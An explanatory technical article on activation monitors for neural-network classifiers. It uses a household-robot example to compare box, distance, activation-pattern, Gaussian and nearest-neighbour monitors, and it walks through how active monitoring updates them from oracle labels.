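# Activation monitors that learn new classes and corrected labels while in use

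## What an activation monitor does and why a fixed one goes out of date

An activation monitor is a program that reads the values in one of a neural network's hidden layers as the network runs, and raises a warning when they do not resemble the values that the training data produced. Researchers have mostly built these monitors for classifiers, networks that assign an input such as a photograph to one class from a fixed list. They usually build the monitor once, before deployment, and then leave it unchanged. In newer work, a person labels the inputs that the monitor flags during use, and the labels change what it accepts later.

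A classifier needs a monitor because its list of classes is fixed. As *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) points out, a classifier must by definition output one of the classes it was trained for, even when the input belongs to none of them. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) gives the example of a robot assistant that arrives in a new home. Suppose, for illustration, that its network learned mugs, books and shoes, and somebody puts an air fryer on the kitchen counter. The network has to output mug, book or shoe, and the robot acts on that answer without any error message. The air fryer belongs to a *novel class*, a class absent from the data used to build the network and the monitor. Lukina and colleagues worry that such mistakes stay undetected and accumulate.

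A network's confidence may not reveal that the air fryer is new to it, because ordinary training does nothing to lower confidence on novel inputs. Most classifiers compute a score for each class, scaled so that the scores add up to one. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, and then fed it a fourth. The scores for the unfamiliar items tended to look like those for familiar ones, either close to certainty for one class or split between two.

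An activation monitor therefore reads a hidden layer of the network, normally one close to the output, called the *feature layer*. For each input, the neurons of that layer produce a list of values called the *activation vector*, which has between 40 and 256 entries in the experiments of Lukina and colleagues. The method assumes, as Henzinger and colleagues state, that inputs produce similar vectors if they belong to the same class and different vectors if they don't. If that holds, an air fryer that the network has classified as a mug should produce a vector unlike those of real mugs. The set of vectors that the monitor accepts for a predicted class is that class's *known region*.

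### Boxes around the training data

Henzinger and colleagues build the known region from boxes. They run the trained network over labelled data, normally its own training set, and record the activation vector of every input that the network classifies correctly. A clustering algorithm then sorts each class's vectors into groups, adding groups until another one brings too little improvement. They draw the tightest possible box around each group by recording the smallest and largest values at every neuron. A box over 40 neurons is stored as 80 numbers, however many images went into it. In use, the monitor checks whether the new activation vector lies in any of the boxes for the class that the network has just predicted. It accepts the prediction if so and raises a *warning* if not.

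Their worked example has two neurons at the feature layer and two classes, mug and book, with one group each. The mugs gave the vectors (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the mug box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. The book box runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. When the network is shown the air fryer, it outputs "mug" and the vector is (0.45, 0.30). The second value is below the mug box's range, and one neuron out of range is enough for a warning. With the same prediction, a vector of (0.02, 0.35) would also have set off a warning, even though it lies inside the book box, because the monitor checks only the boxes of the predicted class.

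The clustering step matters because a box covers everything between its extremes, including regions where no training input landed. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) illustrates this with five vectors, three in one corner of a square and two in the opposite corner. A single box around all five is mostly empty. If that box is divided into 25 equal cells, separate boxes around the two groups touch only 7 of them.

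If an air fryer's vector falls into the empty part of a mug box, the monitor accepts it as a mug. Wu and colleagues often saw this kind of error when they fed pictures of clothes to a monitored network for handwritten digits. The monitors rarely rejected a digit wrongly, but they accepted a great many of the clothes. Smaller groups helped, but a group can be too small, since a box around a single training vector accepts only that vector.

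### When a warning can be trusted

Henzinger and colleagues prove two propositions about their monitor. One is that it never rejects an input that went into building it, which follows directly from the construction, since the boxes enclose all the recorded vectors. (Training images that the network itself got wrong contribute no vector, so the guarantee does not extend to them.)

The other proposition applies only when the known region has *converged*, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge it. Henzinger and colleagues show that the monitor then accepts every correct prediction, so whenever it warns, the input does not belong to the predicted class. To see why, suppose the network correctly classifies a mug whose vector lies outside the mug boxes. Adding that vector would enlarge the boxes, which contradicts convergence.

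This guarantee covers warnings but not accepted inputs. A converged monitor, like any other, still accepts an air fryer whose vector happens to land in a mug box.

There is little reason to think that a real monitor has converged. Convergence is defined over every image the robot could ever see of a class such as mugs, so a finite set of test images can show that a monitor has not converged but can't prove that it has. A rough calculation shows how demanding the definition is. Suppose a class has 1,000 recorded vectors with one box around them, and a new image comes from exactly the same source. At any given neuron, the chance that the new image sets a record high is at most 1 in 1,001, and so is the chance of a record low. A layer of 84 neurons has 168 bounds, so a new image breaks at most 168/1,001, or about 0.17, bounds on average. Because the same odd image often breaks several bounds,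 the share of images that trigger a warning is below 17%, but it need not be close to zero. Splitting the class into several boxes can only raise that share.

Henzinger and colleagues faced similar numbers. Their traffic-sign data held fewer than 1,000 images per class, which they judged too few for the boxes to converge sufficiently, so they used coarser clusters and made the boxes 10% larger. The assumption of "exactly the same source" is also generous. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their networks reached 99% accuracy on the training images and between 71% and 95% on new ones, so training images are probably not a fair sample of how the network processes new pictures. A new home also has different mugs and lighting.

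To imitate convergence, Henzinger and colleagues enlarged the boxes using the known classes of the test set, then ran the monitor on that same test set. The unjustified warnings disappeared, as the first proposition guarantees, so their absence is little evidence of how the monitor would handle the next unseen image. The enlarged boxes still often caught almost as many novel inputs as before. This is encouraging for enlarging a monitor during use, though the "novel" inputs came from the same dataset, from classes the network had not been trained on.

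### What a warning can turn out to be

The monitor gives the same warning whatever the cause, and telling the causes apart requires a true label. *Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023), the extended version of the 2021 paper, distinguishes three cases: an input from a novel class, an input from a known class that the network misclassified, and a correct prediction. Earlier monitors "remain static at prediction time" (Lukina and colleagues), and the consequences differ in each case.

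The monitor is right to warn about the air fryer every time one appears, but someone has to answer the same question each time, because neither the network nor the boxes store the answer. Retraining the network alone does not fix this. If the builders teach it to recognise air fryers but keep the old monitor, the monitor has no box for the new class and also rejects every correct "air fryer" prediction. Lukina and colleagues' central complaint is that the monitor has to change along with the network, or it cannot separate classes the network has since learned from classes that are still unknown.

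The network can also misclassify an object whose correct class is on its list, such as when it classifies a shoe lying on its side as a book. The warning is again justified, and the fixed system repeats both the error and the warning whenever the same view comes up.

The network may also correctly classify an oddly shaped mug whose vector falls slightly outside the boxes. The monitor's warning is then a *false alarm*. With fixed weights and fixed boxes, the same picture triggers the same false alarm every time, which gives people good reason to stop reading the warnings. Henzinger and colleagues distinguish false alarms just outside a box, which suggest that the boxes are too tight, from those far outside, which suggest that the training data lacked something.

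Whether the monitor was wrong about the unusual mug depends on what a monitor is for. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should discard incorrect predictions, and that good scores at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also separates the two tasks, since a model may be right on inputs unlike its training data and wrong on inputs that resemble it. If the monitor's job is to catch incorrect predictions, it was wrong about the mug. For novel classes, catching incorrect predictions and spotting unfamiliar inputs call for the same decision, because the model's prediction is always wrong when the right answer isn't on its list of classes.

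### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

Papers in this literature use "false positive" in two opposite senses. Henzinger and colleagues call a warning a "positive", so a false positive is a false alarm. Research on out-of-distribution detection, the wider field of spotting inputs unlike the training data, often does the reverse. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat known inputs as the positives, so a false positive is an unknown input that the detector accepts. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still defines it that way. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but switch between the two ways of calculating false positives without saying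 so.

The difference in convention can reverse the meaning of a result. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports false positive rates of 60 to 96% on a standard benchmark for detectors set to accept 95% of known inputs. This means that the detectors accepted 60 to 96% of the unknown inputs and rejected only 5% of the known ones. Under the monitoring convention, the same rates would mean that the detectors raised false alarms on 60 to 96% of the known inputs.

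The plain words *false alarm* and *miss* avoid the problem. A false alarm is a warning on a correct prediction. A miss is an accepted input whose prediction was wrong, whether its class was known or novel. Swapping the labels does not fully translate one convention into the other, because the out-of-distribution papers that count known inputs as positives ask only whether the input was known, and ignore whether the network classified it correctly:

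| What happened | Plain term | Monitoring papers | Papers with known inputs as positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on a correctly classified mug | false alarm | false positive | false negative |
| Warning on a shoe classified as a book | justified warning | true positive | false negative |
| Air fryer accepted as a mug | miss | false negative | false positive |
| Shoe accepted as a book | miss | false negative | true positive |

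The last row is the awkward one. The robot is about to shelve a shoe, and one of the two conventions records a success.

### Flag, label, update

Active monitoring, the approach of Lukina and colleagues, updates the monitor using the inputs it flags. An *oracle*, meaning whoever or whatever supplies the true label on request (usually a person), labels each flagged input, and the labelled input joins the stored data. Kueffner and colleagues specify a response for each kind of case, carried out once enough examples of that kind have come in. Air fryers require retraining the network with an extra class, and misread shoes require retraining it on its existing classes. For the odd mug, the network stays the same and the monitor adjusts to *absorb* the input, meaning it accepts that input and others like it from then on.

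The loop depends on the oracle being available and correct. Lukina and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that in some fields, such as medical imaging, such an authority may not exist. The loop also learns only from warnings. If the monitor accepts an air fryer as a mug, it raises no warning and the oracle provides no label, so the miss goes unnoticed unless somebody looks for it. Enlarging the mug box to absorb one mug with a strange handle can also cause new misses, because the box then includes every other vector in the added space, and some of those may belong to air fryers.

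## Choosing a monitor that can be enlarged

After the oracle confirms that an odd mug is a mug, how the monitor adds it depends on what the monitor stores. Candidate monitors can be compared by how they add a labelled input, how much computation that takes, how many other inputs they accept as a result, and whether the input can be removed later. Removal matters because oracles make mistakes. If someone labels an air fryer "mug" and the monitor adds it, the monitor will probably fail to flag the next air fryer.

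### Stretching a box or starting another

The mug box from the earlier example runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. A new mug produces the vector (0.60, 0.50), the monitor warns, and the oracle confirms that it is a mug. The simplest update raises the first neuron's upper bound from 0.52 to 0.60. In a layer of d neurons, this update compares the new vector with the box's 2d bounds and doesn't need any of the earlier mugs. Henzinger and colleagues point out that one can therefore build boxes incrementally, without holding a large dataset in memory.

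The stretched box has 36% more area, and one mug is the only evidence for the whole added strip. In a real layer, the growth multiplies across neurons. If a mug falls outside the box by a tenth of the box's width at each of ten neurons, stretching the box to include it makes the volume 1.1 to the power of 10, or about 2.6, times as large. Volume is only a rough guide to future misses, since inputs may never land in most of the new space, but nobody has checked that space.

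Stretching the box works badly when the new vector is far from the old ones, because the box then covers the gap between them. The builder can instead start a second box around the new vector. A box around one vector has no width and accepts only exact repeats, so the builder has to add a margin, but cannot tell from a single mug how wide to make it.

Undoing a stretch is harder than removing a separate box. Suppose mugs with first values of 0.60 and 0.63 have both stretched the box, and the 0.63 mug turns out to be mislabelled. The bound should return to 0.60, but the box has no record of that value. Rebuilding the box from labelled vectors saved elsewhere solves this. For 1,000 vectors over 40 neurons, that means scanning 40,000 numbers, which takes very little compute, and the active-monitoring loop already stores its labelled inputs.

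Henzinger and colleagues also tried balls and octagons instead of boxes. A ball has the same radius in every direction, so it is too coarse for neurons that work on different scales. Octagons add bounds on pairs of neurons, so their storage grows with the square of the layer's size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, octagons at one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes at four layers took 2 seconds and detected more novel inputs with fewer false alarms.

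### From yes or no to a distance

Lukina and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance and called the result a quantitative monitor. To build it, they first use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activation vectors vary most and describes each vector by its position along them. They drop directions with little variation, which shortens the vectors. They then cluster the shortened vectors as they would for boxes, using the k-means algorithm, which places each cluster's centre at the average of its members.

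Each cluster B has a centre c and a bounding box around its vectors, with radius rᵢ in direction i. The distance from a new vector p to the cluster is

d(p, B) = maxᵢ |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ

The monitor measures how far p is from the centre in each direction, divides by the cluster's radius in that direction, and keeps the largest result. If the predicted class has several clusters, it uses the smallest of their distances. It warns if this distance exceeds the class's *distance threshold*, which starts at 1. The monitor divides by the radius because a shift of 0.05 is small for the mugs' first neuron but large for their second. Lukina and colleagues found straight-line distance unsuitable for networks whose neurons differ in scale.

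As an example, the formula can be applied without the projection to the four mug vectors: (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). Their average is (0.40, 0.48), and their box has radii of 0.11 and 0.03. The new mug at (0.60, 0.50) scores 0.20/0.11 = 1.82 on the first neuron and 0.02/0.03 = 0.67 on the second, so its distance is the larger of the two, 1.82. The air fryer at (0.45, 0.30) has a distance of 0.18/0.03 = 6. The monitor warns about both, but it also gives the oracle the distances, which show that the new mug is much closer to the known mugs than the air fryer is.

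With this formula, the box monitor's guarantee for training inputs no longer holds. The mug at (0.52, 0.48) was used to build the monitor, but its distance is 0.12/0.11 = 1.09, so the monitor rejects it.

This follows from the definition if "centre" means the average, which is what k-means computes, and "radius" means half the box's width, which is the natural reading. The mugs' average on the first neuron is 0.40 and the middle of their box is 0.41, so the accepted region is the original box shifted by 0.01. Lukina and colleagues claim only that most points have a low distance from the centre. Placing c at the middle of the box restores the guarantee, because the points at a distance of at most 1 are then exactly those in the box. Keeping the average and measuring the radius out to the farthest vector also restores it, but makes the region slightly larger.

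The same quirk can undermine an update. Suppose the new mug joins the cluster and the builder recomputes the centre and radii with a threshold of 1. The centre moves to (0.44, 0.484) and the radii become 0.15 and 0.03. The new mug is at distance 1.07, so the monitor still rejects it. The monitor also rejects the original mug at (0.30, 0.45), whose distance has risen from 1 to 1.13. Lukina and colleagues' update also raises the distance threshold, which loosens every cluster of the class.

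### Whether yes-or-no monitors can adapt

A qualitative monitor can still be adaptive, although Lukina and colleagues justify the distance partly by calling earlier monitors, including boxes, "purely qualitative and hence not adaptive". Henzinger and colleagues, all three of whom also wrote the later paper, had already listed enlargement among the operations on a box and noted that an online clustering algorithm could replace their batch one.

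They had also worked out how far to enlarge a box. They draw a line from its centre to a vector outside it and divide the line's length by the length of the part inside the box. The result is the factor by which the box must grow, evenly in all directions, to reach the vector. It equals the largest value of |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ, because the line leaves the box in the direction where that value is largest. This is the quantitative monitor's distance when the centre is the middle of the box. For the new mug, the factor is 0.19/0.11 = 1.73. On MNIST with five known and five novel classes, Henzinger and colleagues found that enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 (presumably 9%) removed every false alarm.

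A yes-or-no answer doesn't rank warnings, so the oracle can't tell a borderline warning from an extreme one, and there is no single number to tune during use. These are good reasons to prefer a distance, but a box can still be enlarged to include a labelled vector without one. This matters when reading the later experiments, which compare a distance that adapts with a box monitor that had no way to adjust after a false alarm.

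### Counting the broken bounds

A newer method, described in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), keeps the boxes but grades warnings with either of two scores. The first counts the monitored values outside a box's bounds, and the second adds up how far outside they fall. In both cases the monitor takes the lowest score among the predicted class's boxes, so a vector inside any box scores zero and the training guarantee still holds.

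How unusual an input appears can depend on the score. If we ignore the rescaling that Yahiaoui and colleagues apply first, the new mug and the air fryer each break one bound, so both have a count of 1. The summed distance is 0.08 for the mug and 0.15 for the air fryer. Lukina and colleagues' formula gives 1.82 and 6, a much wider gap, because it accounts for how little the mugs vary on the second neuron.

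Yahiaoui and colleagues also separate the clustering from the boxes, grouping inputs by a compact description of which parts of the network were active and then drawing boxes around much longer vectors of values from several layers. Building the monitor for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, took 60 seconds. Running the network took 46 seconds, clustering took 14, and computing the bounds took less than a tenth of a second. Anyone who has saved the vectors and their clusters can therefore recompute the bounds almost instantly after finding a bad label.

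On CIFAR-100, when unknown inputs looked quite different from the training data, the count gave an unknown input a higher score than a known one 88.0% of the time, against 82.4% for a method that compares inputs with stored examples. When unknown inputs resembled the training data, the count did worse than that method, at 77.5% against 80.2%. Averaging the score over all classes, weighted by the network's probability for each, closed most of that gap. But with averaging, an update that stretches the mug box can also lower the score of an input that the network classifies as a book.

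Yahiaoui and colleagues list "updateability" among the method's advantages, but they cite the extended active-monitoring paper, which calls box monitors not adaptive. Their own experiments use frozen networks and boxes built once, so they test detection but not updating. On CIFAR-100, detection of similar-looking unknowns fell slightly as the number of clusters rose. They attribute this to noisy bounds in clusters with few members, which is relevant to starting new boxes because a box started from one labelled mug has only one member.

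### On/off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that reads a layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their input is positive, and records one bit per neuron to show whether it is on or off. The known region for a class contains every pattern produced by its correctly classified training images, plus all patterns within a chosen *Hamming distance* of those, meaning the number of neurons at which two patterns differ. The monitor stores this set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that a program follows bit by bit to check whether a pattern is in the set.

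Inserting an input adds its pattern and that pattern's neighbours to the monitor. With 40 neurons and a Hamming distance of 2, one insertion admits up to 821 patterns (the pattern itself, 40 that differ at one neuron and 780 that differ at two). Each pattern covers every vector with the same neurons on, however large the values. In the two-neuron example, all four mugs have both neurons on, and so do the new mug and the air fryer, so the monitor accepts the new mug and the air fryer without any update. A real layer has many more neurons, so the two objects are more likely to produce different patterns, but an on/off monitor still cannot detect unfamiliar magnitudes in a familiar pattern.

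The time and memory needed are harder to predict than for boxes, because the size of the diagram depends on which patterns it holds. When Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a 40-neuron layer, construction took 48 seconds and checking 10,000 images took 17, while boxes over four layers took 8 and 2 seconds. On an 84-neuron layer, construction used up 8 GB of memory. Patterns are also awkward to remove. Deleting a wrongly inserted pattern also removes it for any genuine mug that shares it, and the neighbours of two patterns can overlap, so safe deletion requires a record of which inputs produced which patterns.

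Storing the patterns in a plain list avoids the need for a diagram. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes how to find the Hamming distance between two patterns with one bitwise comparison and a count of the differences. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) recovers some information about magnitude by using two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals the value falls in. Insertion is still the union of two sets, and with suitable interval boundaries the scheme reproduces a monitor based on minimum and maximum values. But two bits for each of 40 neurons means 80 variables in the diagram, close to the size at which Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory. With several bits per neuron, the Hamming distance also no longer equals the number of neurons that differ.

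### Averages instead of extremes

One unusual mug can move a box's bound a long way, because the bound is the lowest or highest value seen. Hashemi and colleagues (2021) instead calculate each interval from a fitted Gaussian, or bell curve, an approach Kueffner and colleagues mention as an alternative to boxes. If the interval is the average plus or minus two standard deviations, the four mugs' values for the first neuron give roughly 0.24–0.56. Adding the mug at 0.60 widens the interval to 0.23–0.65, which accepts the new mug.

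With 1,000 recorded mugs of the same average and spread, the same insertion moves the upper limit only from 0.557 to 0.558, so the monitor still rejects the mug after recording its label. This protects against a single wrong label, but someone who wants to stop one false alarm may have to supply many similar examples. The structure is easy to update because each neuron needs only a count, a sum and a sum of squares. An insertion takes about as much computation as it does for a box, and subtracting a saved vector reverses it exactly. The main weakness is that the structure assumes a bell curve. Yahiaoui and colleagues raise this objection to a related family of detectors, whose Gaussian model may not suit the features of deep networks.

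### Keeping every vector

The most direct option is a nearest-neighbour monitor, which stores the activation vectors themselves rather than a summary of them and warns when a new vector is too far from the stored ones. The builder adds a labelled mug by appending its vector and removes it by deleting that vector. Adding a mug extends the accepted region only to vectors within a radius the builder chooses, and not to the whole space between the new mug and the older ones. If the monitor measures the distance to the tenth-nearest stored vector, for example, one insertion again isn't enough to stop the warning.

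Storing individual vectors takes more memory and search time than storing a box. For 60,000 vectors over 40 neurons, the monitor keeps 2.4 million numbers, while a box keeps 80. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, studied this kind of growing collection with a tool called CLEMONT. It stores every past input and output of a model and raises an alarm when two similar inputs received different outputs, such as two nearly identical photographs of a mug classified as a mug and a book. An input with no close neighbours raises no alarm in CLEMONT, whereas a novelty monitor would warn about it. Both tools must still find every stored point within a fixed radius of the new one, then add the new one to the store.

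Comparing a new input with every stored one takes time proportional to the number of neurons times the number of stored inputs. An index can shorten the search, but most indexes are designed for a fixed collection, and rebuilding one after each insertion would be slow. Gupta and colleagues therefore keep new inputs in a small buffer, which the program searches exhaustively, and older ones in an indexed store. When the buffer reaches a set size, the program moves its contents to the indexed store and rebuilds the index. A larger buffer makes rebuilding less frequent but slows searches, so an intermediate size is best.

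Indexing helps less as vectors get longer. In a k-d tree, a standard index, the number of points to examine grows as n to the power 1 − 1/d, where n is the number of stored vectors and d is their length. With 60,000 stored vectors and 40 neurons, the search still examines about 46,000 points, and the index adds its own overhead. Gupta and colleagues also built an index from binary decision diagrams. On 10.5 million records, it was fastest when each record had few values and the radius was large, but it became the slowest as the number of values grew. On their practical robustness and fairness benchmarks, which had at most tens of thousands of inputs, exhaustive search was the fastest method in every category. An activation monitor for a household robot is probably in that range, so a plain list may be fast enough for years.

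| What the monitor stores | Inserting one labelled input | Cost of inserting | What else becomes acceptable | Removing a wrong insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box bounds | stretch a box or start a padded one | low | the space between the old bounds and the new vector, or the padding | rebuild from saved vectors, or delete the new box |
| Cluster centres, radii and a threshold | move the centre, raise the threshold | low per input | a margin around every cluster of the class | recompute from saved vectors |
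| On/off patterns in a decision diagram | add the pattern and its neighbours | unpredictable | all vectors with those patterns, at any magnitude | needs a record of which inputs share them |
| Gaussian intervals | update the average and spread | low | a little on one or both sides, possibly not the input itself | subtract the saved vector |
| All vectors | append the vector | very low, but later searches slow down | a neighbourhood of the chosen radius | delete the vector |

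For most purposes, boxes seem best for the live check, with the labelled inputs saved alongside them. The boxes keep each check fast, and the saved inputs make it possible to undo every mistake. A distance, preferably measured from the middle of each box, is worth adding to rank the warnings. This recommendation is based on how the structures behave, because none of these works compares the updates on the same stream of labels.

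### Retraining the network to tighten its clusters

Every structure so far takes the activation vectors as given. If a class's vectors are widely scattered, its known region has to be large, and novel inputs land inside it more often. Lowering the distance threshold catches more of them but also rejects more genuine mugs. Kueffner and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by retraining the network so that vectors of the same class lie closer together. They train only on the known classes, because nobody knows in advance that a novel class will be, say, air fryers.

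Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures classification errors. Kueffner and colleagues add a distance loss, the quantitative monitor's distance between each training input and the nearest cluster of its true class. On its own this would ruin the classifier, since the network could satisfy it by packing all inputs together regardless of class. The combined loss is therefore

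L = αβ · (distance loss) + (1 − α) · (classification loss)

The weight β is the total classification loss divided by the total distance loss over the training data. It brings the two to the same scale, because in an already accurate network the distance loss would otherwise swamp the other. The weight α depends on how far the network's accuracy s exceeds a floor chosen by the user:

α = 1 − 10^(−γ), where γ = (max(s, floor) − floor) / (1 − floor)

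With an accuracy floor of 90%, α is 0.9 when the network is 100% accurate, and training focuses on tightening its clusters. α falls to about 0.68 at 95% accuracy and to zero at 90% or below, where training works only on classification until accuracy recovers. In one run on traffic signs, accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to 95%, α fell in response, and accuracy had recovered three epochs (passes through the training data) later.

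A further difficulty is that the clusters come from the network being trained. Each change to the network alters the vectors, which changes the clusters and therefore the loss. Kueffner and colleagues rebuild the monitor after every epoch during the first half of this retraining, then freeze it so that the network has a fixed target. The vectors keep drawing together after the freeze, and some of the old boxes end up empty, so the finished network needs a new monitor.

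In the streaming experiment, the retraining helped most clearly on GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. The system learned 42 classes with the retraining and 37 without it, while precision, the share of warnings that were justified, stayed at 0.67. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the number of classes did not change and precision rose by 0.01. The second-best method on GTSRB, plain boxes, learned 38 classes, four fewer than the retrained system, although Kueffner and colleagues report a lead of five. Plain boxes also had higher precision, at 0.70. The class counts are the highest reached. If that means the count from the best run, some of the lead could be luck, because the retrained system had seven runs and the others had five.

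Kueffner and colleagues also tested the retraining offline, on three datasets with different mixes of known and novel classes. The monitor's accuracy improved in almost every setting, especially where there were several novel classes, while the network's own accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the improvement came from catching more incorrect predictions. False alarms fell on MNIST but sometimes rose on the other two datasets. Where they rose, the false-alarm rate increased by less than the detection rate in all but one case.

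That comparison of rates is less reassuring when novel inputs are rare. Suppose 10 predictions in 1,000 are wrong, detection improves by ten percentage points, and the false-alarm rate rises by five. The monitor then catches one more error but raises about 50 more false alarms, each of which the oracle has to label.

Retraining also makes every saved activation vector obsolete, because the same picture of a mug now produces different values at the feature layer. The operator has to recompute all bounds, patterns, averages and stored vectors from the original pictures. An operator who expects to retrain the network therefore needs to keep the pictures and their labels as well as the vectors.

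## Turning each label into an update

The operator needs a rule for when a label should change the monitor, when it should change the network, and by how much, because saving a labeled picture does not by itself change what the monitor accepts. Lukina and colleagues provide such a rule in their active monitoring algorithm, which handles inputs one at a time.

### One pass through the loop

Before the first input arrives, the program builds a monitor from the trained network and a labelled dataset X. The classes that appear in X are the known classes. For each new picture, the program then does the following:

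1. The network classifies the picture, for example as a mug.
2. The program reads the activation vector at the feature layer and shortens it with the same projection that it used to build the clusters.
3. The monitor computes the vector's distance from the mug clusters and compares it with the mug class's distance threshold, which starts at 1.
4. If the distance is no greater than the threshold, the program returns "mug" and moves on to the next picture.
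5. Otherwise the monitor warns, and the program sends the oracle the picture, the prediction and the distance.
6. The oracle gives the true label, and the program adds the picture and its label to X.
7. The program checks three running scores and either adapts the monitor, retrains the network or leaves both alone.

X therefore starts as the training data and grows only through warnings. Many labels have no immediate effect beyond this, because each kind of update has its own trigger:

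| The oracle's answer when the network output "mug" | What triggers an update, by default | The update |
|---|---|---|
| mug | fewer than 90% of labelled warnings were justified | move the mug clusters' centres and raise the mug threshold |
| shoe (a known class) | the network's score falls below 95% of its original value | retrain the network on the classes it has |
| air fryer (a novel class) | the labelled air fryers reach 5% of the average class size | retrain the network with an extra class and extend the monitor |

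The accompanying text restricts the procedure that adapts the monitor to false alarms, but the printed pseudocode omits this condition. It calls the procedure whenever the program decides not to retrain the network, whatever the oracle answered. A programmer who followed only the pseudocode would therefore raise the mug threshold even when the oracle answered "air fryer".

### When the triggers fire

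The first trigger uses the monitor's precision, which the program can calculate only from warnings the oracle has labelled. If 18 of 20 warnings were justified, precision is exactly 0.9 and the monitor doesn't change. One more false alarm lowers precision to 18/21, or 0.86, and the monitor adapts.

In practice, this trigger may be on most of the time. In the streaming experiments of Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, the quantitative monitor's average precision was between 0.67 and 0.81, below the target on all five datasets, even though about half of the classes were novel at the start. Precision tends to be even lower where novel inputs are rare. For example, with 10 justified warnings and 20 false alarms, precision is 0.33, and the monitor will adapt after almost every false alarm. Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues suggest basing the target on the monitor's initial performance, which seems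 wiser than using 0.9 everywhere.

The second trigger compares the network's current accuracy with its accuracy on a test set before deployment. A network that started at 92% is retrained when its accuracy falls below 87.4%. (The 2021 paper calls this score precision, but defines it as the share of predictions that are correct, which is accuracy.) A network can keep making one particular mistake without setting off this trigger. If shoes lying on their side make up 1% of what the robot sees, the network can get all of them wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

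The accuracy score also depends on which pictures are in the test set. Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues keep a test set separate from the retraining data, but they collect only inputs that the monitor flagged and the oracle labelled. The network's prediction on a flagged input is correct exactly when the warning is a false alarm, so its accuracy on these inputs is one minus the monitor's precision. If the monitor meets its precision target of 0.9, at most 10% of the network's original answers to those inputs are correct, which would trigger retraining at once. The score is only informative if it measures the retrained network's new answers, preferably on a test set that also includes ordinary pictures.

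The third trigger depends on the number of labelled examples of a novel class. The threshold is 5% of the average class size, which is 300 images on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 120 on EMNIST (a larger set that adds handwritten letters) and about 46 on the German traffic signs. For CIFAR-10, Lukina and colleagues lowered it to 1%, or 50 images. These numbers are manageable for a benchmark that streams thousands of images, but too high for a robot in a kitchen. If the robot photographs the air fryer once a day and needs 300 labels, the family will have to label it daily for about ten months. Lukina and colleagues acknowledge that networks need many examples to learn a class, and point to methods that work with fewer.

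### A copy of the network does the learning

The program retrains a copy of the original network. Lukina and colleagues call the copy "an assistant to ongoing active monitoring" and say it is not meant to replace the original. The copy lets the monitor keep up with new classes, and they judge their system mainly by how well the monitor detects errors. Because the copy learns new classes from relatively few images, it is often less accurate than a network trained on all the classes from the start.

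This leaves open which network's answer the robot should use. Once the copy has learned air fryers, it may correctly output "air fryer" for a picture that the original network still classifies as a mug. In the pseudocode, the retrained network replaces the original in the same variable, so the program returns the copy's answer whenever the monitor accepts it. This fits poorly with the statement that the copy is only an assistant. A cautious operator could let the robot act only when both networks agree and the monitor accepts their answer. The robot would then leave air fryers alone until someone had tested the copy and deliberately put it into service.

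### How far the threshold moves

After a false alarm, and provided that precision is below its target, the program adapts the monitor in two steps. It first moves the cluster centres to take account of the data collected since they were last computed. It then raises the distance threshold of the predicted class from d* to

new d* = d* + (d − d*) × s\*/s

Here d is the distance of the input that caused the false alarm, and d − d* is how much the threshold would have to rise to accept that input. The learning threshold s* is the number of examples needed to learn a new class, and s is the number of examples of the predicted class collected in X. Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues call s\*/s a discount factor and say it reduces the influence of outliers.

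The odd mug from the earlier example had a distance of 1.82. If the mug class has 6,000 examples and s* is 300, the factor is 0.05 and the threshold rises from 1 to 1 + 0.82 × 0.05, or about 1.04, so the monitor would still reject the odd mug. If the network has just learned mugs from 300 examples, the factor is 1 and the threshold rises to 1.82, so the monitor accepts the mug from then on.

Because the rule doesn't trust a single example, one label in a large class does little to stop a distant false alarm from recurring. If the family keeps using the odd mug and its distance stays at 1.82, each label closes about a twentieth of the remaining gap. After 14 labels, the threshold is about 1.42. It approaches 1.82 but never reaches it, so the family will have to keep confirming that the mug is a mug unless the centres move enough to close the rest of the gap. The rule works better for false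 alarms just outside the threshold, because labelling a different odd mug may raise the threshold past them.

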